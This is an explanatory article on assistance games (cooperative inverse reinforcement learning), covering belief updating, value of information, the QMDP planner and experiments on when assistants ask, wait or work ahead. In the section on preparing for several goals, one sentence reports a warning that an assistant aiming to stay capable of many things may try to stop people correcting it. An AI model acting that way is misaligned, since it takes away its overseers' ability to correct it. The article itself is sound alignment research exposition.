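# How assistance games produce assistants that ask, wait and hold back

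## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who work towards the same goal when only the person knows what the goal is. The same reward function scores them both. The assistant starts with a range of possibilities for what the person wants and has to act while it is still learning from what the person does. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, proposed the model as an alternative to the usual practice of writing an objective into a machine for it to maximise. Written objectives are easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

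An assistant that plays an assistance game well may ask questions, postpone a decision until it has the answer, and avoid changing things the person may want left alone. Nobody has to program these behaviors separately. They can arise from the shared reward and the assistant's uncertainty about it. Whether they do depends on the details of the game's definition and on what the assistant assumes about the person.

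In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, Dylan Hadfield-Menell imagined a household robot watching its owner get up, wash and go for a coffee. If the robot inferred the reward behind this behaviour and adopted it as its own, it would wash its own face and then try to drink the coffee. The owner would rather have the coffee ready after washing. So the robot's objective has to be the owner's reward from the start, and the robot learns only what that reward consists of.

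### The players and the rules

In the definition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give, the game has these parts:

- S, the set of world states: where the cups are, whether the kettle is full.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant. The two sets can differ.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves to state s′ after both players act in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One member of it, θ, fixes what this human wants. It stays the same for the whole game and only the human sees it.
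- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same number for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior: a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from the prior. At each step, both players see the current state, choose an action and see the other's action, and then the world moves to its next state. Reward here is a score on the outcome, and the assistant does not see this score. Its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) depends only on the states and actions so far. If the assistant could see the score, it could often work out θ from that alone.

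A pair of policies, πᴴ for the human and πᴿ for the assistant, earns a certain reward on average. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write this joint expected return as

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of the game and the expectation averages over the opening draw, the chance element in the world and any chance element in the policies. Because the average takes in θ, a robot that serves coffee drinkers superbly and tea drinkers badly pays for it in proportion to the tea drinkers in the prior. Nothing in the formula mentions learning or teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that both players nevertheless have a reason to do them, since a better-informed assistant earns more for the two together.

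The reward parameters, θ, can be simple or elaborate, depending on the task. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), θ is a goal from a finite list, such as the dish someone means to cook or the computer folder someone is looking for. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a coding task θ could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. In their experiments, which use the game Minecraft, θ is the block-by-block plan of a house. The assistant's actions usually include doing nothing, so that it can hold back. They may also include asking a question, in which case the reply is an observation.

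This game is idealised in several ways. It has one human, who knows θ and whose θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell conceded on AXRP that the game people are really in has many humans, shifting rewards and partial information on all sides. The designer must also supply Θ. Fern and colleagues see no clear way for their assistant to discover the list of goals from observation, because goals, unlike actions, can't be observed directly. The choice of Θ matters because a θ with prior probability zero stays at zero however strong the evidence for it.

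### Updating the belief

The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over θ. Each time the human acts, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every θ by the probability that a human with that θ would have acted this way, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

Suppose the robot's owner has either coffee or tea in the morning, and the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to coffee and 0.4 to tea. The owner starts by filling the kettle. An owner who wants tea does this nine times in ten, but one who wants coffee does it only three times in ten, because there is also an espresso machine on the counter. Multiplying each initial probability by the chance of filling the kettle gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for coffee and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for tea. The robot divides each result by their sum, 0.54, and now assigns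 a probability of one third to coffee and two thirds to tea.

The figures 0.9 and 0.3 are the robot's human model, its assumption about how a person with each θ behaves. If the robot assumed that coffee drinkers fill the kettle as often as tea drinkers, the same observation would not have changed its belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify this as a distinctive feature of assistance games: how the belief changes depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done if they had wanted something else. Two robots with the same prior and the same observations can therefore reach different beliefs if their human models differ.

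### A fixed human, or a partner

Suppose the human follows a fixed policy that the designer knows. The human can then be treated as part of the environment, and the assistant's problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker acts in a world whose state it can see only in part. Here the unseen part is θ, and the human's actions are clues to it. Fern and colleagues describe the problem as a set of ordinary planning problems, one for each goal, that share the same world. At the start of an episode one is chosen at random, and the assistant cannot see which. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the assistance POMDP and credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that solving it is equivalent to finding the assistant's best policy for a fixed human policy. *NOPA* (2023), a design for home assistants, has a similar structure. Its helper sees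 the whole state of the household but not the other agent's goal, and its expected reward is the probability that the current state satisfies the goal, minus a penalty for the helper's own action.

The assistant policy that maximises J for a given πᴴ is a *best response* to that πᴴ, but the pair can still have a low J. A *jointly optimal* pair maximises J over both policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the difference with an example in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

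If the human acts as though alone, they make two staples when θ is below one half, two paperclips when it is above, and one of each only at one half. The robot's best response is to continue the pattern, with 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. For a human with θ = 0.49, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The human gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains about 4 overall. The same choice is better for the human whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot has no reason to change its reply. Hadfield-Menell (2021) calls such a pair of mutual best responses a pedagogic equilibrium in his thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Averaged over all values of θ, the improvement is modest, about 69.3 against 69, because only one human in nine falls in the middle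 band. But it proves that a human who acts as though alone and a robot that responds to that human as well as it can are not always the best pair.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) prove that finding the best pair of policies also reduces to solving a single POMDP, even though two players with different information have to plan together. In the reduction, an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see gives each of them a rule, and the human's rule specifies what to do for every possible θ. Some optimal pair therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. But this pair is the best the two could do if they agreed on their policies beforehand, and real people have made no such agreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it infeasible to program both players. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore build a model of the human, hold it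 fixed and look for a best response, though even that takes a lot of computation in large games.

The framework came from two lines of work, one that treats the human as fixed and one that treats the human as a partner. In the first, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published an early version of their model in 2007 as the "assistant POMDP". In 2010 Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* introduced the term "hidden-goal MDP", which the 2014 article kept. This work takes the human's policy as given, and the 2014 article adds that the policy need not be optimal in any sense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is an efficient way to do the task. They made the human a second decision-maker with reasons to teach, and treated learning and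 acting as a single problem instead of first estimating the reward and then acting on the estimate. They called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Hadfield-Menell prefers to call CIRL the simplest base case of a wider family of assistance games, but later papers, including Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's, mostly use the two names interchangeably.

### What an answer is worth

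Whether an assistant has any reason to wait or to ask depends on how much better it could choose afterwards. The *value of information* measures this. It is the expected reward of choosing after an observation, less the expected reward of choosing now:

E over answers [ max over actions of expected reward given the answer ] − max over actions of expected reward now

In the kitchen example, before the owner has touched the kettle, the probability that the owner wants coffee is 0.6 and the probability that they want tea is 0.4. The right drink is worth 10, no drink is worth 0, and the wrong drink is worth −5 because someone has to pour it away. The expected value of making coffee is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 and that of making tea is 1, so a robot that must choose at once makes coffee. If the robot can watch the owner's first move before choosing, each entry below is the probability of that move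 times the expected reward of the robot's action after it.

| Robot's action | Owner fills the kettle | Owner does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Make tea | 2.7 | −1.7 | 1.0 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best action for each move | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

Watching raises the robot's expected reward from 4.0 to 6.7, a gain of 2.7. A truthful answer to "coffee or tea?" would guarantee the right drink and a reward of 10, so asking before watching would add 6. Asking would add 5 after the owner has filled the kettle, but only about 1.3 after the owner has left it alone, because the robot is then 91 per cent sure that the owner wants coffee. Any penalty for asking must be subtracted from these gains.

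The table also shows why the value of information cannot fall below zero. A robot that has watched can still take the best single row in both columns, which gives it exactly what it would have had without watching. Picking the best entry in each column can therefore never total less. The gain is zero when one action is best whatever the robot sees. The statistician I. J. Good published essentially this proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets it out and finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares the rise in expected reward with a second measure that decision analysts use, the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn the answer. The rise in expected reward is the natural measure in an assistance game, where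 everything, including the nuisance of a question, already counts toward the reward.

Good's result holds only if making the observation doesn't itself reduce the planner's utility, and if the planner updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action under its new belief. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. For example, on a third of the mornings when the owner fills the kettle, the robot makes tea although the owner wants coffee.

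The planner computes this average with its own probabilities, including those in its model of the human. Suppose the espresso machine has broken and the owner now fills the kettle every time for coffee, while the robot still assumes a three in ten chance of this. The robot will make tea whenever it sees the owner fill the kettle. Its true average reward is 0.36 × 10 − 0.60 × 5 − 0.04 × 5 = 0.4, whereas a robot that always made coffee without watching would earn 4. The robot calculates that watching raises its average reward by 2.7, when it actually lowers it by 3.6.

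## Why one policy for learning and acting behaves differently

An assistant has to learn what a person wants and act on it. A designer can build a separate module for each job, one to estimate the reward and another to act on the estimate. In an assistance game, a single policy does both. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, argued for the single policy on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does). He was explaining *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper he wrote with colleagues. He said that the idea was not new and that the paper was meant to explain why he preferred assistance games to other things the field could be doing.

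### Two modules

Shah calls the two-module design *reward learning*. The first module estimates the reward by asking the human questions or just watching them. The second module acts to earn as much reward as it can under that estimate. Inverse reinforcement learning is an example, since the robot watches a demonstration of the whole task and does the task itself only in a later episode.

The guess can be a probability distribution over reward functions, and the second module then maximises the expected reward under that distribution. In the kitchen example, with coffee still at 0.6 and tea at 0.4, suppose the wrong drink gives a reward of −20 instead of −5. If the second module receives only the best guess, coffee, it makes coffee. If it receives the whole distribution, it calculates an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 for coffee and makes nothing. Shah added that a reward learner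 could be even more cautious by maximising the worst-case reward or the fifth percentile. So a reward learner can stay uncertain and act sensibly on its uncertainty.

A system with separate modules for learning and acting can't plan on becoming less uncertain. Once the learning module passes its belief b to the acting module, the acting module maximises Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ), which is an ordinary reward function with no unknown parameters left to learn.

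Shah attributes the benefits of assistance to using one policy for both learning and acting. Because the policy predicts what it will learn as well as choosing actions, it can plan to use information it doesn't have yet. For example, a robot can make a pie crust before it can ask which filling to use. The assistant acts to learn about θ when it predicts that the information will help it get more reward.

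### How a system is trained and what it does afterwards

Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from what the trained system does. Learning from human feedback, in which people demonstrate a task, compare two attempts at it or correct a mistake, is a way of training. He uses "reward learning" and "assistance" to describe how the trained system behaves, and developers could use human feedback to produce either kind of system.

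The two are easy to confuse because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, looks like reward learning. Developers fit a reward model to people's ratings and then train the chatbot to score well on it. But the resulting chatbot is a single policy that reads a conversation and produces the next message, which can be a question. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it trains chatbots to produce single replies that people rate highly. This is an objection to judging replies one at a time. Training could still use human feedback if people rated whole conversations, and a question that led to a better result could then earn a higher score.

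### Reward learning as assistance in two phases

According to Shah, reward learning is equivalent to assistance restricted to a communication phase followed by an action phase. He left the technical definitions out of the interview.

Any reward-learning system can be written as one assistant policy. For the first k steps, the policy follows the first module's rule for asking and watching. After that, it follows the second module's plan for the belief it had reached at step k. An assistant policy only has to give an action for every possible history, and this one does.

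Conversely, suppose the assistant follows the best policy among those that only communicate for k steps and only act afterwards. If nothing in the second phase carries information about θ, the assistant's belief about θ does not change after step k. The best way to continue is then to maximise expected reward under that belief, as the second module does in reward learning.

The condition about the second phase matters because an owner who walks around the kitchen while the robot works is still giving it clues, which a two-phase robot doesn't use.

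People often suggested to Shah that the two modules take turns, with ten steps of learning, then ten of acting, and so on. His paper calls this *interactive reward learning*. He said it doesn't work because the modules still don't communicate. While acting, the robot plans as if its belief will never change again, even when its next turn to learn is only a few steps away.

### Why the best single policy is at least as good

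Let Π be the set of all assistant policies and Π₂ the set of two-phase policies. Every policy in Π₂ is also in Π. For any human policy πᴴ, therefore,

max over π in Π of J(πᴴ, π) ≥ max over π in Π₂ of J(πᴴ, π)

because adding options can't lower a maximum. The two sides must use the same prior, the same human model, and the same questions at the same costs. Otherwise the comparison would partly measure, say, the advantage of having cheaper questions. The argument also covers designs whose modules take turns, since these too are policies in Π.

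The single policy does strictly better when some information arrives only after work has begun, or can be obtained then at a smaller loss. Suppose the wrong drink again loses 5 and asking a sleepy owner "coffee or tea?" loses 2. The owner will also object on seeing the robot start the wrong drink, which loses 3 in wasted ingredients and annoyance. A two-phase robot can ask first, which is worth 10 − 2 = 8, or make coffee without listening, which is worth 4. The single policy can also start on the coffee and switch to tea if the owner objects, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. If asking lost only 1, asking first would be worth 9, so both robots would ask and the single policy would have no advantage.

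A robot whose modules take turns learning and acting might also earn the 8.8, but only by luck. It would start on the coffee because coffee has the highest expected reward, and then hear the objection when it next learns. If the wrong drink carried a penalty of 20, the robot would value coffee at −2 and do nothing, although starting on the coffee would still be worth 8.8 to a robot that planned for the owner's possible objection.

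Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that an answer is worth nothing to a policy that takes the same action whatever the answer is. This explains why a module with a fixed plan has no use for information. The updated belief, averaged over the possible answers, equals the current belief, and the expected reward of a fixed action is linear in the belief, so on average the answer leaves that reward unchanged. In the kitchen, hearing "coffee" raises the value of making coffee from 4 to 10, and hearing "tea" lowers it to −5. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, these values average 4.

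They also built an assistant, REVOIR, that weighs the value of information before each message. A language model proposes a few hypotheses about what the user means, and REVOIR estimates whether asking or acting has the higher value after subtracting a penalty for the user's effort. In one test, a second language model played the user on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions with several possible meanings each. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, a version of REVOIR built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B asked about 2 to 5.6 questions, depending on how many words the user was willing to read and write. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR needed only 2 to 4 clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, and its answers were about equally good. The other methods tested with this model all used more clarifications when corrections were possible. REVOIR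 is the only one that estimates the value of a correction in advance, much like the robot that starts on the coffee.

### From the best policy to a working assistant

The inequality doesn't show how large the advantage is. In the kitchen example, no policy can average more than 10, so a robot that earns 8 by asking first could gain at most 2. If the robot can ask a question at the start without losing any reward, and the answer tells it everything it needs to know, the advantage is zero.

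*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) proves that separating learning from acting is suboptimal in a related problem, where a strategy repeatedly chooses between two options with noisy payoffs and unknown averages, like two slot machines. A strategy that explores for a while and then commits to one option is necessarily suboptimal, even if it uses the results so far to decide when to stop exploring. But the only way to learn about an option in this problem is to choose it, so every choice both earns a payoff and provides information. An assistant that can ask questions before it starts work may lose much less by separating learning from acting.

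The inequality also assumes that the human model is correct. A two-phase robot ignores what the owner does during the second phase, so it can't misread that behaviour. A robot with a single policy uses it, and can do worse than the two-phase robot if its human model is wrong, like the robot that kept making tea because it didn't know the espresso machine had broken.

Finding a good policy is also difficult. Shah said that his paper describes agents that are optimal under the mathematical formulation but doesn't cover how to obtain them in practice. Exact belief updates over every possible reward function take too much computation, and he listed algorithms for optimising that formulation directly as remaining work.

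In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, PPO, a standard training method, had to learn to predict the house and build it at the same time, from one noisy reward. The first PPO assistant built none of the house, and the best, which had extra training signals, built about 7 per cent. The method that worked, AssistanceZero, has separate outputs for predicting the goal and choosing actions, and its assistant built 27 per cent with the same simulated human. Its predictions depend on the whole history of the game and feed into a search over future moves, so the assistant keeps learning while it builds. A system can therefore have separate parts for learning and acting without dividing its time into two phases.

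Planning algorithms can also undervalue information when they have too little time. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) examines POMCP, a planner that chooses actions by simulating many possible futures. POMCP would gather information whenever this was worthwhile if it had unlimited time, but with limited time it uses more of its simulations on other actions. This is because gathering information delays the reward and helps only in simulations where the planner happens to follow it with the right sequence of actions.

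Language models show a similar weakness. On CondAmbigQA, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini as an assistant that could reason and then choose whether to ask or answer. Above the "low" setting for reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into composing an answer. The freedom to mix asking and acting in any order evidently wasn't enough to make the assistant ask when it should.

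The restricted design did better in a household test by the same researchers. In the ADAPT benchmark, an assistant prepares meals in a text simulation for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started on the meal, while the competing assistants could ask at any point. When it had examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. The result is consistent with the inequality, which compares the best policies of each kind, but it suggests that when the user can answer everything at the start, choosing good questions matters more than being able to ask them later. The user was again a simulation, so the test didn't measure how patient real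 people would be with the questions.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms, with a performance guarantee, that let a human and an assistant both improve over many rounds. In each round, the human acts on private information and the assistant responds. The guarantee compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned, so they may still fall short of the optimum.

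### QMDP, a planner that never pays for information

Because exact planning takes so much computation, engineers often use approximations. One of the simplest is QMDP, which *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) credits to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. In an assistance game it gives each action the score

Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q(s, a; θ)

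with the sum again over θ. Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward from taking action a now and then acting as well as possible with full knowledge of θ. The planner solves one ordinary planning problem for each θ and averages the results under its belief. In effect it assumes that all uncertainty will end after the next step, whatever the assistant does.

Suppose the sleepy owner now gives no clues and makes no objections unless the robot asks. Asking takes a minute and lowers the reward by 2 in total, for the delay and the disturbance. Waiting a minute without asking lowers it by 1.

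| Robot's next action | QMDP score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 4 | 4 |
| Make tea | 1 | 1 |
| Ask | 8 | 8 |
| Wait a minute | 9 | 7 |

QMDP chooses to wait because it assumes that the robot will know the right drink a minute later, which gives waiting a score of 9. But the robot will know no more than before, and its best option then will be to ask, so waiting is actually worth 8 − 1 = 7. A minute later the belief and the scores are the same, so QMDP waits again, losing 1 a minute for as long as the owner stays silent. It would still prefer waiting if the penalty for asking were only slightly larger than the penalty for waiting a minute. So an assistant that waits isn't necessarily planning to learn anything.

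*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* notes that the QMDP value is an upper bound on the true value. QMDP can overestimate the true value but never underestimate it, because it assumes the planner will have knowledge that it may not get.

The second module of a reward learner assumes the opposite, that its uncertainty will never end, so it would make coffee at once. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) draws the same contrast between QMDP and a method called hindsight optimisation, which treats the uncertainty as unchangeable. Neither method has a reason to gather information, because hindsight optimisation assumes it is unobtainable and QMDP assumes it will arrive without effort. A QMDP robot does update its belief when it happens to see something useful. But *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) points out that the method separates inference from decision-making,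 and that any reduction in uncertainty is incidental.

QMDP remains in use because it is fast. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) applies it to real-time planning for self-driving cars. Once the planner has fixed the first action, the possible futures become independent problems that a processor can solve in parallel. QMDP's assumption is probably less harmful on the road than in the kitchen, because other drivers reveal much about their intentions as they move, whether or not the car tries to find out. In some assistance games, the assumption is correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of these games in which the human's action can reveal the goal in a single step, so a two-player version of QMDP solves them exactly.

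## Making plans that depend on answers not yet given

The first advantage Shah claims for assistance is that a robot can plan around something it will learn only later. In his example on TalkRL, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't talk to her while she is at the office. A guess would probably be wrong, but the crust is the same for all three pies. The robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and add it.

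The robot starts on the crust before choosing a filling, and it plans to use whichever one Alice names. This is a *conditional plan*, a plan whose later steps depend on observations the planner has not yet made.

### What the plan is worth

Shah gave no numbers, so these are illustrative. The right pie is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. Making the crust, asking the question and adding the filling take one step each, and Alice is home from step 3. The robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to apple and 0.3 to each of the other fillings. A robot that guesses finishes at step 2, and each step of delay beyond that reduces the reward by 1.

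| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Crust | Apple | | | | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Idle, then ask | Wait | Wait | Ask | Crust | Alice's choice | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Crust first | Crust | Wait | Ask | Alice's choice | | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The robot can find the best plan by working backwards. At step 3, with the crust ready, adding apple is worth 4 − 1 = 3. Asking is worth 8, because every answer leads to the right pie at step 4. At step 2, a robot with a crust can therefore get 4 by adding apple or 8 by waiting. A robot without a crust can get 8 by making one then, but only 7 if it waits again.

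A two-phase reward learner can earn at most 7 here. It can't start on the crust until Alice has answered.

### When it pays to work ahead

Guessing is worth 10 times the probability of the most likely filling, so it beats the conditional plan only when that probability is above 0.8. The robot should also guess if Alice will be away for too long. If she comes home at step h, the conditional plan is worth 11 − h. If she returns at step 7, both options are worth 4, and if she returns later, guessing is better.

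The robot has to predict that it will get a chance to ask, but it needn't be certain. Suppose Alice comes home at step 3 with probability q and otherwise stays out all evening. If she stays out, the robot can still add apple at step 3, for an average of 3. Waiting is then worth 8q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 5q, which is more than the 4 it averages without waiting whenever q is above 0.2. But if the robot thinks Alice is 90 per cent likely to come home when the true figure is 10 per cent, it waits and averages 3.5 instead of 4.

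Finally, there must be useful work to do during the wait. In this example, working ahead saves as many steps as the shared work takes, up to the length of the wait. The work does not have to suit every goal. If cherry pies needed a different crust, the robot could still make the crust for apple and blueberry first. Assuming almost no penalty for a wasted crust, it would finish at step 4 with probability 0.7 and at step 5 otherwise, for an average of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.7.

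### Preparing for any of several goals

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a general result about this kind of preparation. In its *delayed specification assistance game*, the human reveals θ at some step t, and the assistant can learn nothing about it before then. The paper compares the assistant to a restaurant that prepares before its customers order, and to an Uber driver who has no passenger yet and drives to a spot near several likely ones.

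Once the assistant knows θ, it should simply do what is best for that θ. What remains is how to act until then. The proof by Turner and colleagues splits the expected reward into two parts:

E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ V̄(sₜ) ]

The sum runs over the steps before t. R̄(s) is the reward in state s, averaged over every possible θ. V̄(s) is the most reward the assistant could get from s onwards if it knew θ, averaged in the same way. The first part rewards the assistant for doing well on average before the answer comes, and the second rewards it for being in a good position when the answer arrives. A finished crust improves the robot's position whichever pie Alice wants, but an apple filling helps only if she wants apple and otherwise leaves the robot with the wrong pie.

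If the human reveals θ with the same probability p at every step, the assistant can find its best policy by solving an ordinary planning problem with no hidden information. In that problem, the reward in each state is (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄(s), and the discount factor is (1 − p)γ. A higher p puts more weight on preparation. If the human will never reveal θ, the assistant's best policy is to maximise the average reward R̄, which in the kitchen means guessing.

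This simplicity depends on the strong assumption that the human reveals everything at once, at a time the assistant can't influence. The assistant therefore never has to decide whether to ask. The result explains why a robot would make the crust but not why it would then ask Alice. Turner and colleagues also warn that an assistant that aims to stay capable of many things may try to stop people from correcting it.

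### Taking turns instead

Shah said that reward learning can't express the pie plan. This is true by definition for a two-phase system, since the plan involves work both before and after the question. A system whose modules take turns can carry out the same four steps if the turns happen to end at the right times.

Suppose the acting module goes first. It plans as if its belief will never change, so it chooses to make an apple pie. If its turn lasts two steps, it makes the crust, adds apple and earns 4 on average. If its turn lasts one step and the learning module then keeps control until Alice has answered, the system earns the full 8. If the modules swap after every step, the acting module makes the crust at step 1, the learning module finds nobody to ask at step 2, and the acting module adds apple at step 3. The system then averages 3, which is less than a robot earns by guessing straight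 away.

Alternation therefore recovers the plan when an answer arrives after the shared work but before the first step that depends on the goal. If Alice came home at step 2, even the system that swaps after every step would make the crust, ask her and finish the right pie at step 3. A designer who knows the recipe could also end the acting turn after the crust, but would then be supplying the foresight the system lacks.

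Even with well-timed turns, the acting module can choose the wrong work. Suppose the robot can prepare the crust and the filling in either order. Both orders finish an apple pie at the same time, so the acting module has no reason to prefer one. But if the robot prepares the apples first and Alice wants something else, it has to prepare another filling as well as the crust. With a one-step acting turn, starting with the apples averages 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4, while starting with the crust guarantees 8.

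The acting module may also do nothing, as it did when the wrong drink carried a penalty of 20. If the wrong pie carried a penalty of 10, the robot would stand idle until Alice answered and earn 7 instead of 8.

A designer could fix all these cases by giving the acting module the time of the next answer and letting it plan for each possible reply. The module would then be doing what Shah means by assistance.

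QMDP, the planner that assumes all its uncertainty will end after the next step, follows most of the best plan without such help. It makes the crust at step 1 because it assumes the filling will be known at step 2. At step 2 the filling is still unknown, and QMDP waits because it now assumes the answer will arrive by step 3. When Alice comes home, it scores asking and waiting equally, at 8. If the question annoyed her even slightly, QMDP would wait forever, as it did with the sleepy owner. If she announced her choice as she walked in, it would follow the best plan from start to finish.

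### What experiments have measured

The direct evidence that assistants work, wait, ask and then finish comes from small constructed examples like Shah's. Turner and colleagues' experiments are also small, and cover only preparation. They used two grid worlds and scored each agent on its reward over ten steps plus the most it could still get after learning the true goal. One agent pursued the goal it had, while the other was also penalized for changing how well it could pursue a set of random goals. Neither planned for when it would learn the true goal. The penalized agent scored higher for 780 of 1,000 randomly generated true goals in one world but only 493 in the other, and Turner and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

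Experiments with people have tested whether a robot should start helping before it is sure of the user's goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), users steered a robot arm with a joystick to pick up an object or spear a bite of food. The robot inferred the user's goal from the joystick and added its own movements. One version helped only once it was confident about a single goal. In the feeding task, this took an average of 29.4 seconds, and the robot helped for only 31 per cent of the time. The other version used QMDP (under the name "hindsight optimization"), and turned the fork and moved it towards all the bites while still unsure which one the user wanted.

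With the QMDP robot, users finished both tasks faster and moved the joystick less. They preferred it for the feeding task but had no clear preference for the simpler grasping task. Some users said the early help with turning the fork and approaching the food was the most useful, because this was the slowest part of the job. This early help is like making the crust, except that the robot never had to plan a question. Javdani and colleagues chose QMDP partly because the user's steering constantly supplies information. They also cite earlier findings that people get frustrated when a machine keeps consulting them.

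In a third task, users wrapped boxes while the robot stamped other boxes. The QMDP robot reduced the time users spent idle or in collision with it, but results for total completion time were mixed. The robot that waited until it was confident could then use a better motion planner, which made up for some of its late start.

Laidlaw and colleagues designed their Minecraft game to include tasks that require different amounts of knowledge about the goal. Digging a foundation requires very little, while adding the final decorations requires specific information. Their assistant watched the human mark out a foundation and then dug it. This too is early work that suits many goals, but the assistant can't ask questions in this game, so it can't make plans that depend on the answers.

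Other researchers have measured how quickly an answer loses its value when an assistant works without planning for it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, assume that information arriving at time t is worth at most 1 − C(t) times its value at the start, where C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. After the assistant makes the crust, C is zero, so the limit hasn't fallen. After it makes a guessed filling, C is one half, so the limit is half the starting value. The assumption makes most sense when the assistant can't redo its work.

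They tested it by removing a detail from the instructions for 84 computer tasks and supplying it 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the way through. The agents were language models from late 2025, and they couldn't ask for the detail. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks with software tools, the missing detail was sometimes the goal itself. The figures below are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

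| When the agent learned the goal | Success on MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|
| From the start | 80% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |
| 90% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. According to the abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the code-repair results contradict this. Agents that learned the goal 90 per cent of the way through those tasks succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for agents that never learned it. Some of the repairs took a single action, so "late" information arrived at the start. On a third set of tasks, simulated office work, the agents did so badly even with full instructions that when they learned the goal made no reliable difference.

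None of these agents knew that the information was coming, so they had no reason to do the shared work first. This may partly explain the steep fall on MCP-Atlas. An agent that expected the answer at the halfway point could have arranged its work to make better use of it. Gulati and colleagues didn't compare agents that expect an answer with agents that don't, a comparison that would isolate the value of conditional planning.

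In a separate test on the office tasks, three models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, with its first question coming 43 per cent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The simulated user was available from the start, so there was little reason to wait, except perhaps to check whether the files already contained the answer.

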